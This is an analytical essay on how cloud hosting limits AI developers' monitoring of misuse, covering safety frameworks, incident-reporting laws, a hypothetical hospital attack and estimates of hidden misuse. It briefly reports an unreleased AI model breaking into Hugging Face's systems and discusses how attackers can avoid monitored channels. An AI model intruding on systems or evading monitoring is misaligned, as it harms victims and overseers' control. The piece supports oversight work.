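Anthropic publishes something close to a table of how much of its internal traffic it monitors. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor examines every response of a certain type from common agent tools, while another examines 25% of the more consequential actions by coding agents and 0.02% of the least risky traffic. Readers would learn more about coverage from a similar table for customer traffic, with a row for Bedrock, than from any of the promises in the policy.

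Claude Gov has fewer protections than either. Anthropic supplies it on AWS's Secret and Top Secret networks without requiring the classifiers that block dangerous answers, and relies on the government to vet users and control the buildings they work in. Anthropic notes that millions of Americans hold the necessary clearances. It also can't see Claude Gov's risk scores, so its case for safety there depends almost entirely on the government.

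### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It treats usage monitoring as one way to show that a dangerous capability is safe to release. The argument is that if a model answers a harmful request, automated systems and staff will catch the user before the harm becomes unacceptable. Microsoft does the monitoring on Azure, so OpenAI can make that argument there only by relying on results that Microsoft hasn't publicly promised to share.

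In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new document's section on critical safety incidents covers detection, triage, investigation and reporting outside the company. Detection is the difficult step for misuse on Azure, because OpenAI's staff can't investigate an incident until Microsoft, a victim or a journalist tells them about it.

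Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. Google updates the safety case after release as it learns more from testing and as the threats it expects change. Google needs a clause about outside hosts less than Anthropic does, since it answers most Gemini requests itself. But it also sells Gemini for use in customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection, and updating a safety case for those deployments would depend on what the customers report.

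### Amazon and Microsoft as hosts

Amazon and Microsoft also have safety frameworks, but they wrote them mainly as developers. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated AI research in models that Amazon builds. If one of those models crossed the hacking threshold, Amazon would have to add safeguards or hold back the release. That requirement doesn't cover Fable, which Amazon offers on Bedrock but didn't build, even if Fable is far better at hacking than any Amazon model.

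Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which has the same title as OpenAI's later document, includes abuse monitoring among Microsoft's protections, along with channels for customers and outsiders to report serious incidents. It doesn't commit Microsoft to passing those reports to the developer of a model it hosts.

AWS agreed to review flagged Fable traffic because Anthropic demanded it, and this is the strongest duty that a host is publicly known to have accepted. This suggests that developers can get more from hosts by bargaining than they are likely to get from the hosts' voluntary frameworks. It also means the duty lasts only as long as Anthropic insists on it.

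### What European rules require

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes voluntary safety frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws make some of what developers had volunteered to do compulsory and, like the frameworks, focus on the company that trained the model.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to an outcome such as a death, serious damage to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act gives little detail on how developers should find out about incidents. For guidance, they can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which helps them show they are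 complying. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it.

The Code's safety chapter requires post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model's effects after release. A developer that builds its own products on a model must monitor the model in those products. For other uses, the Code lists possible methods, including user feedback, bug bounties and logging that protects privacy. It doesn't require a developer to have access to every host's traffic.

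Developers also have to look for incidents outside their own systems. They must review sources such as police reports, news stories and incident databases, and make it easy for users and companies that build on their models to report problems. This is the most useful part of the Code for a model on Bedrock, because Anthropic may not be able to read the thief's prompts but must still check for news reports of the misuse.

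The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. Developers have two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The time starts when the developer knows that someone used its model and reasonably suspects a causal link between the model and the harm.

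Amazon and Microsoft accepted these duties for their own models. When AWS hosts Claude, the Code treats Anthropic as the developer and doesn't require AWS to report an incident to Anthropic.

### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves these duties to separate compliance documents, so removing a clause from the policy doesn't necessarily change what California can enforce.

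Developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public, including AWS employees, can also report incidents to the Office, but the law doesn't require AWS to report incidents involving another company's model.

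The definition of an incident is narrow. For misuse, it mostly means harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Most of the cases in developers' threat reports would fall well short of this definition.

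New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the agreement behind the final law, her office said this period would start when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. Under the bill that the legislature passed earlier in 2025, the period would also have started when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred, which would have made it harder to delay reporting by continuing to investigate.

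| Rules | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Must a host tell the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
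| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | No |

These rules cover very little government use. California excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that can't see into a classified network will usually have no legal duty to report what happens there.

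### A break-in that Anthropic can't see

Suppose the thief steals the bank's AWS credentials and uses Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock to break into a hospital in Germany. AWS keeps no prompts or answers from this model. The attack begins on day 1. On day 12 the hospital's computers fail, an ambulance has to go to another hospital, and a patient dies.

AWS has the best chance of noticing early, because its classifiers may have flagged the bank's account for hacking. But none of the AI rules above requires AWS to look for the thief or tell Anthropic.

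The bank may notice a strange bill and cancel the credentials. It may have to report the theft to its own regulators, but these rules don't require it to tell Anthropic. The hospital will certainly notice, and if the thief got into patient records, European data protection law gives it 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator. But the hospital can't see which AI model the thief used, so its report won't mention Claude.

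Anthropic has a duty to monitor, but all it can see is a news story about a hospital. On day 90 the police find the thief's notes and tell Anthropic that Claude helped with the attack. Anthropic then has until day 95 to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office, and until day 100 to report the death. A breach report on day 95 would meet the deadline, even though the hospital's computers failed 83 days earlier.

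| Who | Duty to look for the misuse | Must tell | Deadline in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | None under these AI rules | Nobody under these AI rules | None |
| The bank | None under these AI rules | Possibly its own regulators | Depends on the regulator |
| The hospital | Must protect its own systems | The data protection regulator, if patient data was exposed | 72 hours after learning of the breach |
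| Anthropic | Monitor the model and check outside reports | The EU's AI Office | Day 95 for the breach, day 100 for the death |

California wouldn't require a report, even if the hospital were in Los Angeles, because only one person died and a human directed the attack. If the thief had instead used Claude's expert-level help to release a pathogen that killed 60 people, Anthropic would have 15 days from discovery, or until day 105, to report it. New York's law, once in force, would give it until day 93.

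These dates depend heavily on which channel the thief used. If the thief had used Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would have had the prompts, and its investigators might have understood the attack by day 13. The five-day deadline would have fallen on day 18, which is 77 days earlier than in the Bedrock case. If the thief had used Fable on Bedrock, an AWS reviewer might have read the prompts on day 13, but Anthropic's five-day period still wouldn't have started unless AWS told it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic would have had an alert but not the text. It is unclear whether such an alert makes a developer "aware" of an incident, though an alert that gives only a type of harm probably doesn't.

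A developer that sees less therefore has more time to report. Developers probably don't give up access to traffic for this reason, since they have much stronger commercial reasons, but the reporting deadlines give them no reason to ask hosts for more information. The AI Act's duty to "keep track of" incidents might give them one. A regulator could argue that a developer isn't keeping track if it sells a model through Amazon and never arranges to hear about serious misuse there. That would be a demanding reading of the Act, and developers could fairly reply that the Code lets them choose among several ways of monitoring.

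Other laws deal with this better. American health privacy law counts a breach as discovered on the day an organisation would have known about it through reasonable diligence, so a hospital can't delay its reporting deadline by failing to check. Federal law on child sexual abuse material requires whichever online service finds it to report it, without waiting for another company. AWS has to report what it knows about on Bedrock. Anthropic listed 12,614 reports from matching known images in the first half of 2026, and describes its own detection as covering its first-party services.

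A similar rule for AI could require a host to tell the developer within a few days of suspending a customer for serious misuse. Hosts would object that they owe customers confidentiality, and that a mistaken report could get an innocent security company banned from several services. They could address much of that concern by reporting only cases a person had confirmed, and by sending the customer's identity and the type of misuse but no prompts. Such a rule wouldn't have helped in the hospital case, because AWS had no stored text that a person could use to confirm the misuse.

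## How missing traffic affects the case for revising a framework

Developers often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. About a third of Claude's usage probably never reaches Anthropic, so the company's record of misuse is probably incomplete. This could weaken the case only for revisions that relied on that record, and most of the reasons developers have published for their revisions rely on something else.

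### Where evidence of misuse comes in

A revision can move a threshold (the capability level at which stricter safeguards apply), change how the developer judges its safeguards, or add or drop a category of risk.

Developers write most thresholds so that they can test for them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI can test for this before release, even if nobody has ever tried to misuse a model this way. In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. This seems right, since developers should set the threshold before an engineered pandemic can happen.

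Some thresholds depend on usage. One in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, where sabotage by the model could make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments. A test can show whether Claude is capable of sabotage, but not how many officials have stopped checking its work. Anthropic might get a rough idea of this reliance from its contracts, but it can't see what happens on a classified network, so a government could come to rely on Claude this heavily without Anthropic knowing.

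Evidence of misuse matters most when a developer judges its safeguards. OpenAI lists three claims it might make about malicious users. The first is that they can't get dangerous help from the model, because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. Red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, can support that claim without customer traffic. The second is that monitoring will catch malicious users before they do too much harm. That claim is hard to support on a channel the developer can't monitor. The third is that the people with access are trustworthy, but on a cloud-run channel the host usually knows more about them than OpenAI does.

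OpenAI has five criteria for categories of risk. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that people couldn't have caused it in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A real case could help show that a route is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't need one.

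Competition and cost are also reasons to revise a framework. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI can learn about the rival's model by testing it, but the effect on overall risk depends partly on what attackers do when a model refuses them. OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent a lot of harm if many of those attackers give up, but little if they all switch to the rival's model.

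| Reason for a revision | Main evidence | Does hidden traffic weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a dangerous capability | Tests and expert judgment | Only slightly |
| Users can't get around the safeguards | Red-teaming and bug bounties | Somewhat, because attackers may use methods that testers missed |
| Monitoring catches misuse in time | Cases caught and missed | Yes |
| Customers with access are trustworthy | Vetting and investigations | Yes |
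| Organisations rely heavily on the model | Records of how they use it | Yes |
| A rival has weaker safeguards | Tests of the rival's model | No |
| Relaxing safeguards would add little risk | What attackers do after a refusal | Yes |
| A safeguard is too expensive | Engineering and business costs | No |

### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, the risk that a model could be unusually good at changing what people believe or do. OpenAI removed this category in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, the second of four levels.

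OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria. The framework was for severe harms, and OpenAI thought many of the problems with AI persuasion needed solutions across society, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, so its reasoning is hard to check.

As stated, the reason doesn't depend on how much misuse OpenAI had seen. OpenAI could have found 50 influence operations or 500 and still concluded that none of them could kill thousands of people. An operation that set off mass violence would be strong evidence against that conclusion, but people would probably notice the violence whether or not OpenAI had the prompts.

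Missing traffic matters more for the protections that replaced the framework's coverage of persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three: the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse. A model on Azure keeps what it learned in training, but Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, would have to notice a customer there breaking the campaigning rule.

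The result of a persuasiveness test doesn't depend on which company later runs the model. Axios reported that OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate its models for persuasiveness, so the company came to depend more on investigations, which cover only some channels. But OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, so some testing may have continued outside the framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that it remained to be seen how the change would work in areas such as politics.

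Persuasion is easier than most misuse to detect without seeing the prompts, because an influence operation usually has to publish something. Outside researchers can find a network of fake accounts without knowing which model wrote its posts. They would have much more trouble finding an operation that persuaded people one at a time in private messages.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It gave three main reasons for the rewrite.

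Anthropic's first reason for revising its framework was that tests had been inconclusive. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

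Anthropic also said that American politics had turned against regulation, so governments were less likely to require the same safeguards of every developer. Finally, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

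None of these reasons depends on how often customers misuse Claude. Seeing all of Bedrock's traffic wouldn't have helped Anthropic judge whether one company could defend itself against a hostile state. Someone who thinks the rewrite was a mistake should therefore argue about the tests, the politics or the competition.

Seeing more traffic might have helped clarify the unclear test results. A laboratory trial measures whether a model can help people do dangerous work, while usage records can show whether anyone is trying to do it and where they get stuck. But very few people try to build biological weapons, and some of their questions would look like ordinary science, so the risk could easily have remained unclear.

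Anthropic also defended part of the old policy. It said its ASL-3 protections "did prove feasible" at a reasonable cost, and that it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers. Feasible here means that Anthropic could build and afford them. Anthropic didn't claim in its announcement that the protections had stopped real attackers on every channel, which it would have needed usage data to show.

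A smaller revision in May 2025 came closer to relying on usage. Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, partly because it thought large numbers of people were more likely to get unrestricted help through a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of harmful question, than through a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic presented this as a judgment about how attacks would happen, but it is also a claim about how likely jailbreaks are, so a record of how often people find them would be relevant.

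Anthropic's published reasons for the eight revisions of its policy include no cases of customer misuse. The experience it did cite came mostly from running the policy. In 2024, for example, it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests.

Misuse may still have influenced these decisions in private. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the teams monitoring its products pass what they learn to its other safety teams. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI lists monitoring after release, lessons from other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, but doesn't say how much of its models' usage that monitoring covers. An outsider therefore can't tell whether OpenAI left a threshold unchanged because misuse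 was rare or because it hadn't seen the misuse.

### Later changes that cite experience

OpenAI's August 2026 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework was partly a response to an incident in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions weren't strong enough. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was also making the changes because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023.

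This experience came from OpenAI's own research systems, not from customers, so hidden customer traffic doesn't weaken it. Hidden traffic doesn't weaken that month's decision about hacking either. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's highest level of hacking capability. OpenAI based that on internal tests and expert assessments, and Astra had no customers whose traffic could have been missing.

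Customer misuse has had more influence on rules outside the frameworks than on the frameworks themselves. Anthropic says it regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers based on how people use its models. It also justified its June retention rule by citing attacks that show up only across many requests. Hacking has no threshold in Anthropic's framework, yet ai.rud.is identified it as the strongest influence on the changes in the August Risk Report, including the decision to retain data.

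Developers can change classifiers and retention rules faster than they can change a framework, and a wrong guess about misuse is easier to correct in those rules and classifiers. But hidden traffic also affects these protections most, because developers base them on the misuse they have seen.

### Estimating the total from the cases a developer can see

A developer that uses its case count in a revision has to make an assumption about how common misuse is in the usage it can't see. Let x be the number of cases it found, v the share of usage it can see, and r the rate of misuse in hidden usage divided by the rate in visible usage. An r of 3 means that misuse is three times as common per unit of hidden usage.

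If total usage is 1, the developer found x cases in v units, a rate of x/v. The other 1 − v units have r times that rate, so they contain r(1 − v)x/v cases. Adding the two gives

total = x(1 + r(1 − v)/v)

Suppose the developer sees 52% of usage and finds 100 cases of misuse there. If r is the rate of misuse in the usage it can't see divided by the rate in the usage it can, the total is about 118 cases when r is 0.2, 192 when r is 1 and 377 when r is 3. The 52% is an illustration, taken from the share of Anthropic's revenue that didn't come through cloud companies. The table gives totals for other shares, including 67%, the middle estimate of the share of Claude's usage that reaches Anthropic.

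| Share of usage the developer sees (v) | r = 0.2 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 106 | 130 | 190 |
| 67% | 110 | 149 | 248 |
| 52% | 118 | 192 | 377 |
| 43% | 127 | 233 | 498 |

Even if developers knew that v was exactly 67%, the total could still be 110 or 248, depending on r. They could measure v fairly easily by counting tokens, but to measure r, someone has to look for misuse in the hidden usage.

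The formula also assumes that the developer finds every case in the traffic it can see, which no developer does. If it finds only half, each total doubles, so 192 becomes 385 after rounding. Poor detection on the developer's own service could therefore cause a bigger error than the missing cloud traffic. A thief who uses both Anthropic's API and Bedrock might also count as either one case or two.

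How much the error matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing how many investigators to hire would want to know whether there are 118 cases or 377. A decision about biological weapons depends more on whether any of the hidden cases is serious, and the formula doesn't estimate severity.

### When the developer finds nothing

If x is zero, the formula gives a total of zero for any r and any v. That can't be right, because a developer who sees only 1% of usage could then prove there was no misuse anywhere. The mistake is to treat the visible rate as exactly zero when it might just be very low.

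Suppose a developer can see a million accounts and would recognise a certain kind of misuse in any of them. If each account had probability p of misuse, independently of the others, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p) to the power of a million. That chance is below 5% when p is greater than about three in a million. If the developer finds nothing, it can therefore be fairly confident that the rate of misuse among the accounts it can see is below about three in a million.

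If the million accounts are 52% of the total, another 923,000 are hidden. If misuse is equally common among the hidden accounts, they would contain at most about three cases. If it is 100 times as common, they could contain up to 277. Finding no misuse in the visible accounts doesn't rule this out, because it gives no information about the ratio between the two rates. Attackers who know which channels the developer can read could make that ratio very large by avoiding them.

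Anthropic (2026) reported finding no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, and in the same sentence mentioned safeguards that greatly reduce what those models can do in cyberattacks. The safeguards may well explain the finding, but attackers might also have preferred older models with weaker protections, or used Fable where Anthropic couldn't search. Knowing how many hacking requests the classifiers blocked on each channel would help distinguish these explanations. If the classifiers blocked thousands of requests and no attacks succeeded, the safeguards would be the main explanation.

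### Four replies

Developers have several good replies to the worry about hidden traffic. Each depends on a factual claim that someone could check.

**Classifiers run everywhere.** In its rules for Covered Models, Anthropic tells customers with temporary zero data retention that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. If the classifiers work equally well on every channel, attackers get no extra help with dangerous tasks by using a channel Anthropic can't see. Anthropic could support this reply by publishing the results of its identical-prompt tests and the share of real requests blocked on each platform. The gap in its contractors' traffic showed that this evidence needs to cover every route to the model. Even perfect test results wouldn't cover attacks made of small, harmless-looking requests. It is also unclear how Anthropic enforces its rules on Bedrock,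 where it has no accounts to ban.

**Hosts do their own monitoring**, and AWS may be better than Anthropic at recognising an AWS customer whose credentials have been stolen. But a developer that relies on this monitoring needs to know how much it catches. Monthly totals from the hosts would help, and the developer could also test the monitoring with the host's agreement. For example, Anthropic could open 20 ordinary-looking accounts on Bedrock and have each one carry out a harmless imitation of a known attack over two weeks. If AWS noticed 16 of them, Anthropic would have good reason to rely on its monitoring. If AWS noticed two, its low number of suspensions would be very weak evidence that misuse is rare.

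**Tests matter more than traffic.** This is the best of the four replies, and it is mostly correct for capability thresholds. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Tests have also improved. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. It compared the system with bug bounties run from April to September on its biological weapons classifiers.

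But testers can only try what they or their software come up with. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use and misuse. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called OpenAI's published tests a mixed bag and pointed out that the framework contains little about them. A developer could support this reply by publishing how often its investigators found a harmful ability or a jailbreak in customer traffic that its tests had missed. If that happened once in three years, missing a third of the traffic would matter much less than if it happened every month.

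**Hidden customers are safer.** This claim means that r is below 1. Anthropic could partly check it today, because it can see cloud customers on Claude Platform on AWS and in Foundry. It could compare their rate of misuse per unit of usage with that of direct customers. If the cloud customers' rate were a fifth as high, 0.2 would be a reasonable first guess at r for Bedrock. But this comparison would miss attackers who choose Bedrock because Anthropic can't see it. Filling that gap would require the hosts' own figures on suspensions and stolen credentials.

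### What a developer could publish

The most useful thing a developer could publish is a table of coverage by channel, updated whenever it revises its framework. The example below uses invented figures.

| Channel | Share of usage | How much of it investigators can search | Confirmed misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own apps | 35% | 98% | 60 cases |
| Its API and other services it runs | 32% | 80% | 40 cases |
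| Services run by cloud companies | 33% | None | 15 cases, reported by the hosts |

A reader could calculate from this table that investigators can search about 60% of all usage, and that hosts report roughly a quarter as much misuse per unit of usage as the developer finds in the usage it can search. The table wouldn't show whether cloud customers misuse the model less or hosts are worse at finding misuse, but an audited sample could.

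Suppose an independent auditor examined a random 5% of the accounts on the cloud-run services and found five cases. That would suggest about 100 cases in total, so the hosts would have caught only 15% of them. With so few cases found, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 230, but even 30 would be twice what the hosts reported.

The auditor should sample accounts rather than single requests, because some misuse shows only across many requests. But AWS doesn't keep the content of ordinary Claude requests, so it would have to start storing some for the audit. Customers who chose Bedrock to avoid such storage would have a legitimate complaint. A voluntary sample would be less intrusive, but attackers wouldn't volunteer, and someone stealing accounts might avoid companies that had volunteered. The best compromise seems to be to review a random sample inside the host's systems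 and release only the totals.

Developers have published some information about how much they monitor. Anthropic gives figures for how much of its internal traffic it monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors its frontier models across "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal one where the models use tools. This doesn't show what share of usage is monitored, because a company could monitor nine settings out of ten and still miss half its traffic if the tenth is a large cloud platform such as Azure. Much of this monitoring also seems designed to catch models misbehaving, and OpenAI doesn't give separate figures for customers misusing them.

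AWS once said it might share classifier metrics with developers. This is a partial precedent for host-reported flags, but neither AWS nor Anthropic has published any such metrics.

Outside reviewers could check a coverage table, and both developers already have some outside review. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives external reviewers a Risk Report with few or no redactions and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must say whether the report contains enough information to judge the risks, so a reviewer could point out that it omits how much customer traffic Anthropic can search. But the policy requires this review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can largely automate AI research, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Anthropic also commissions an outside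 check roughly once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but this check doesn't cover how well they worked.

Under its framework, OpenAI has outside experts stress-test its safeguards if it decides a release needs this and good testers are available. These testers could show whether a jailbreak works, but neither company commits in its framework to giving outsiders a sample of customer traffic.

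Contracts could limit which usage figures Anthropic can publish, since it lists obligations to third parties among the reasons it may redact a Risk Report. If its agreement with AWS keeps usage figures confidential, Anthropic might have to leave Bedrock out of the table. It could still publish one combined figure for all cloud-run services, which would reveal less about any one host's business. The July version of its policy also requires it to disclose any removal, at least in general terms.

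Developers may also worry that a low coverage figure would embarrass them. One response to Anthropic's August Risk Report is mildly encouraging. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming but came away with a somewhat better view of the situation, partly because Anthropic had revealed so much that it didn't have to.
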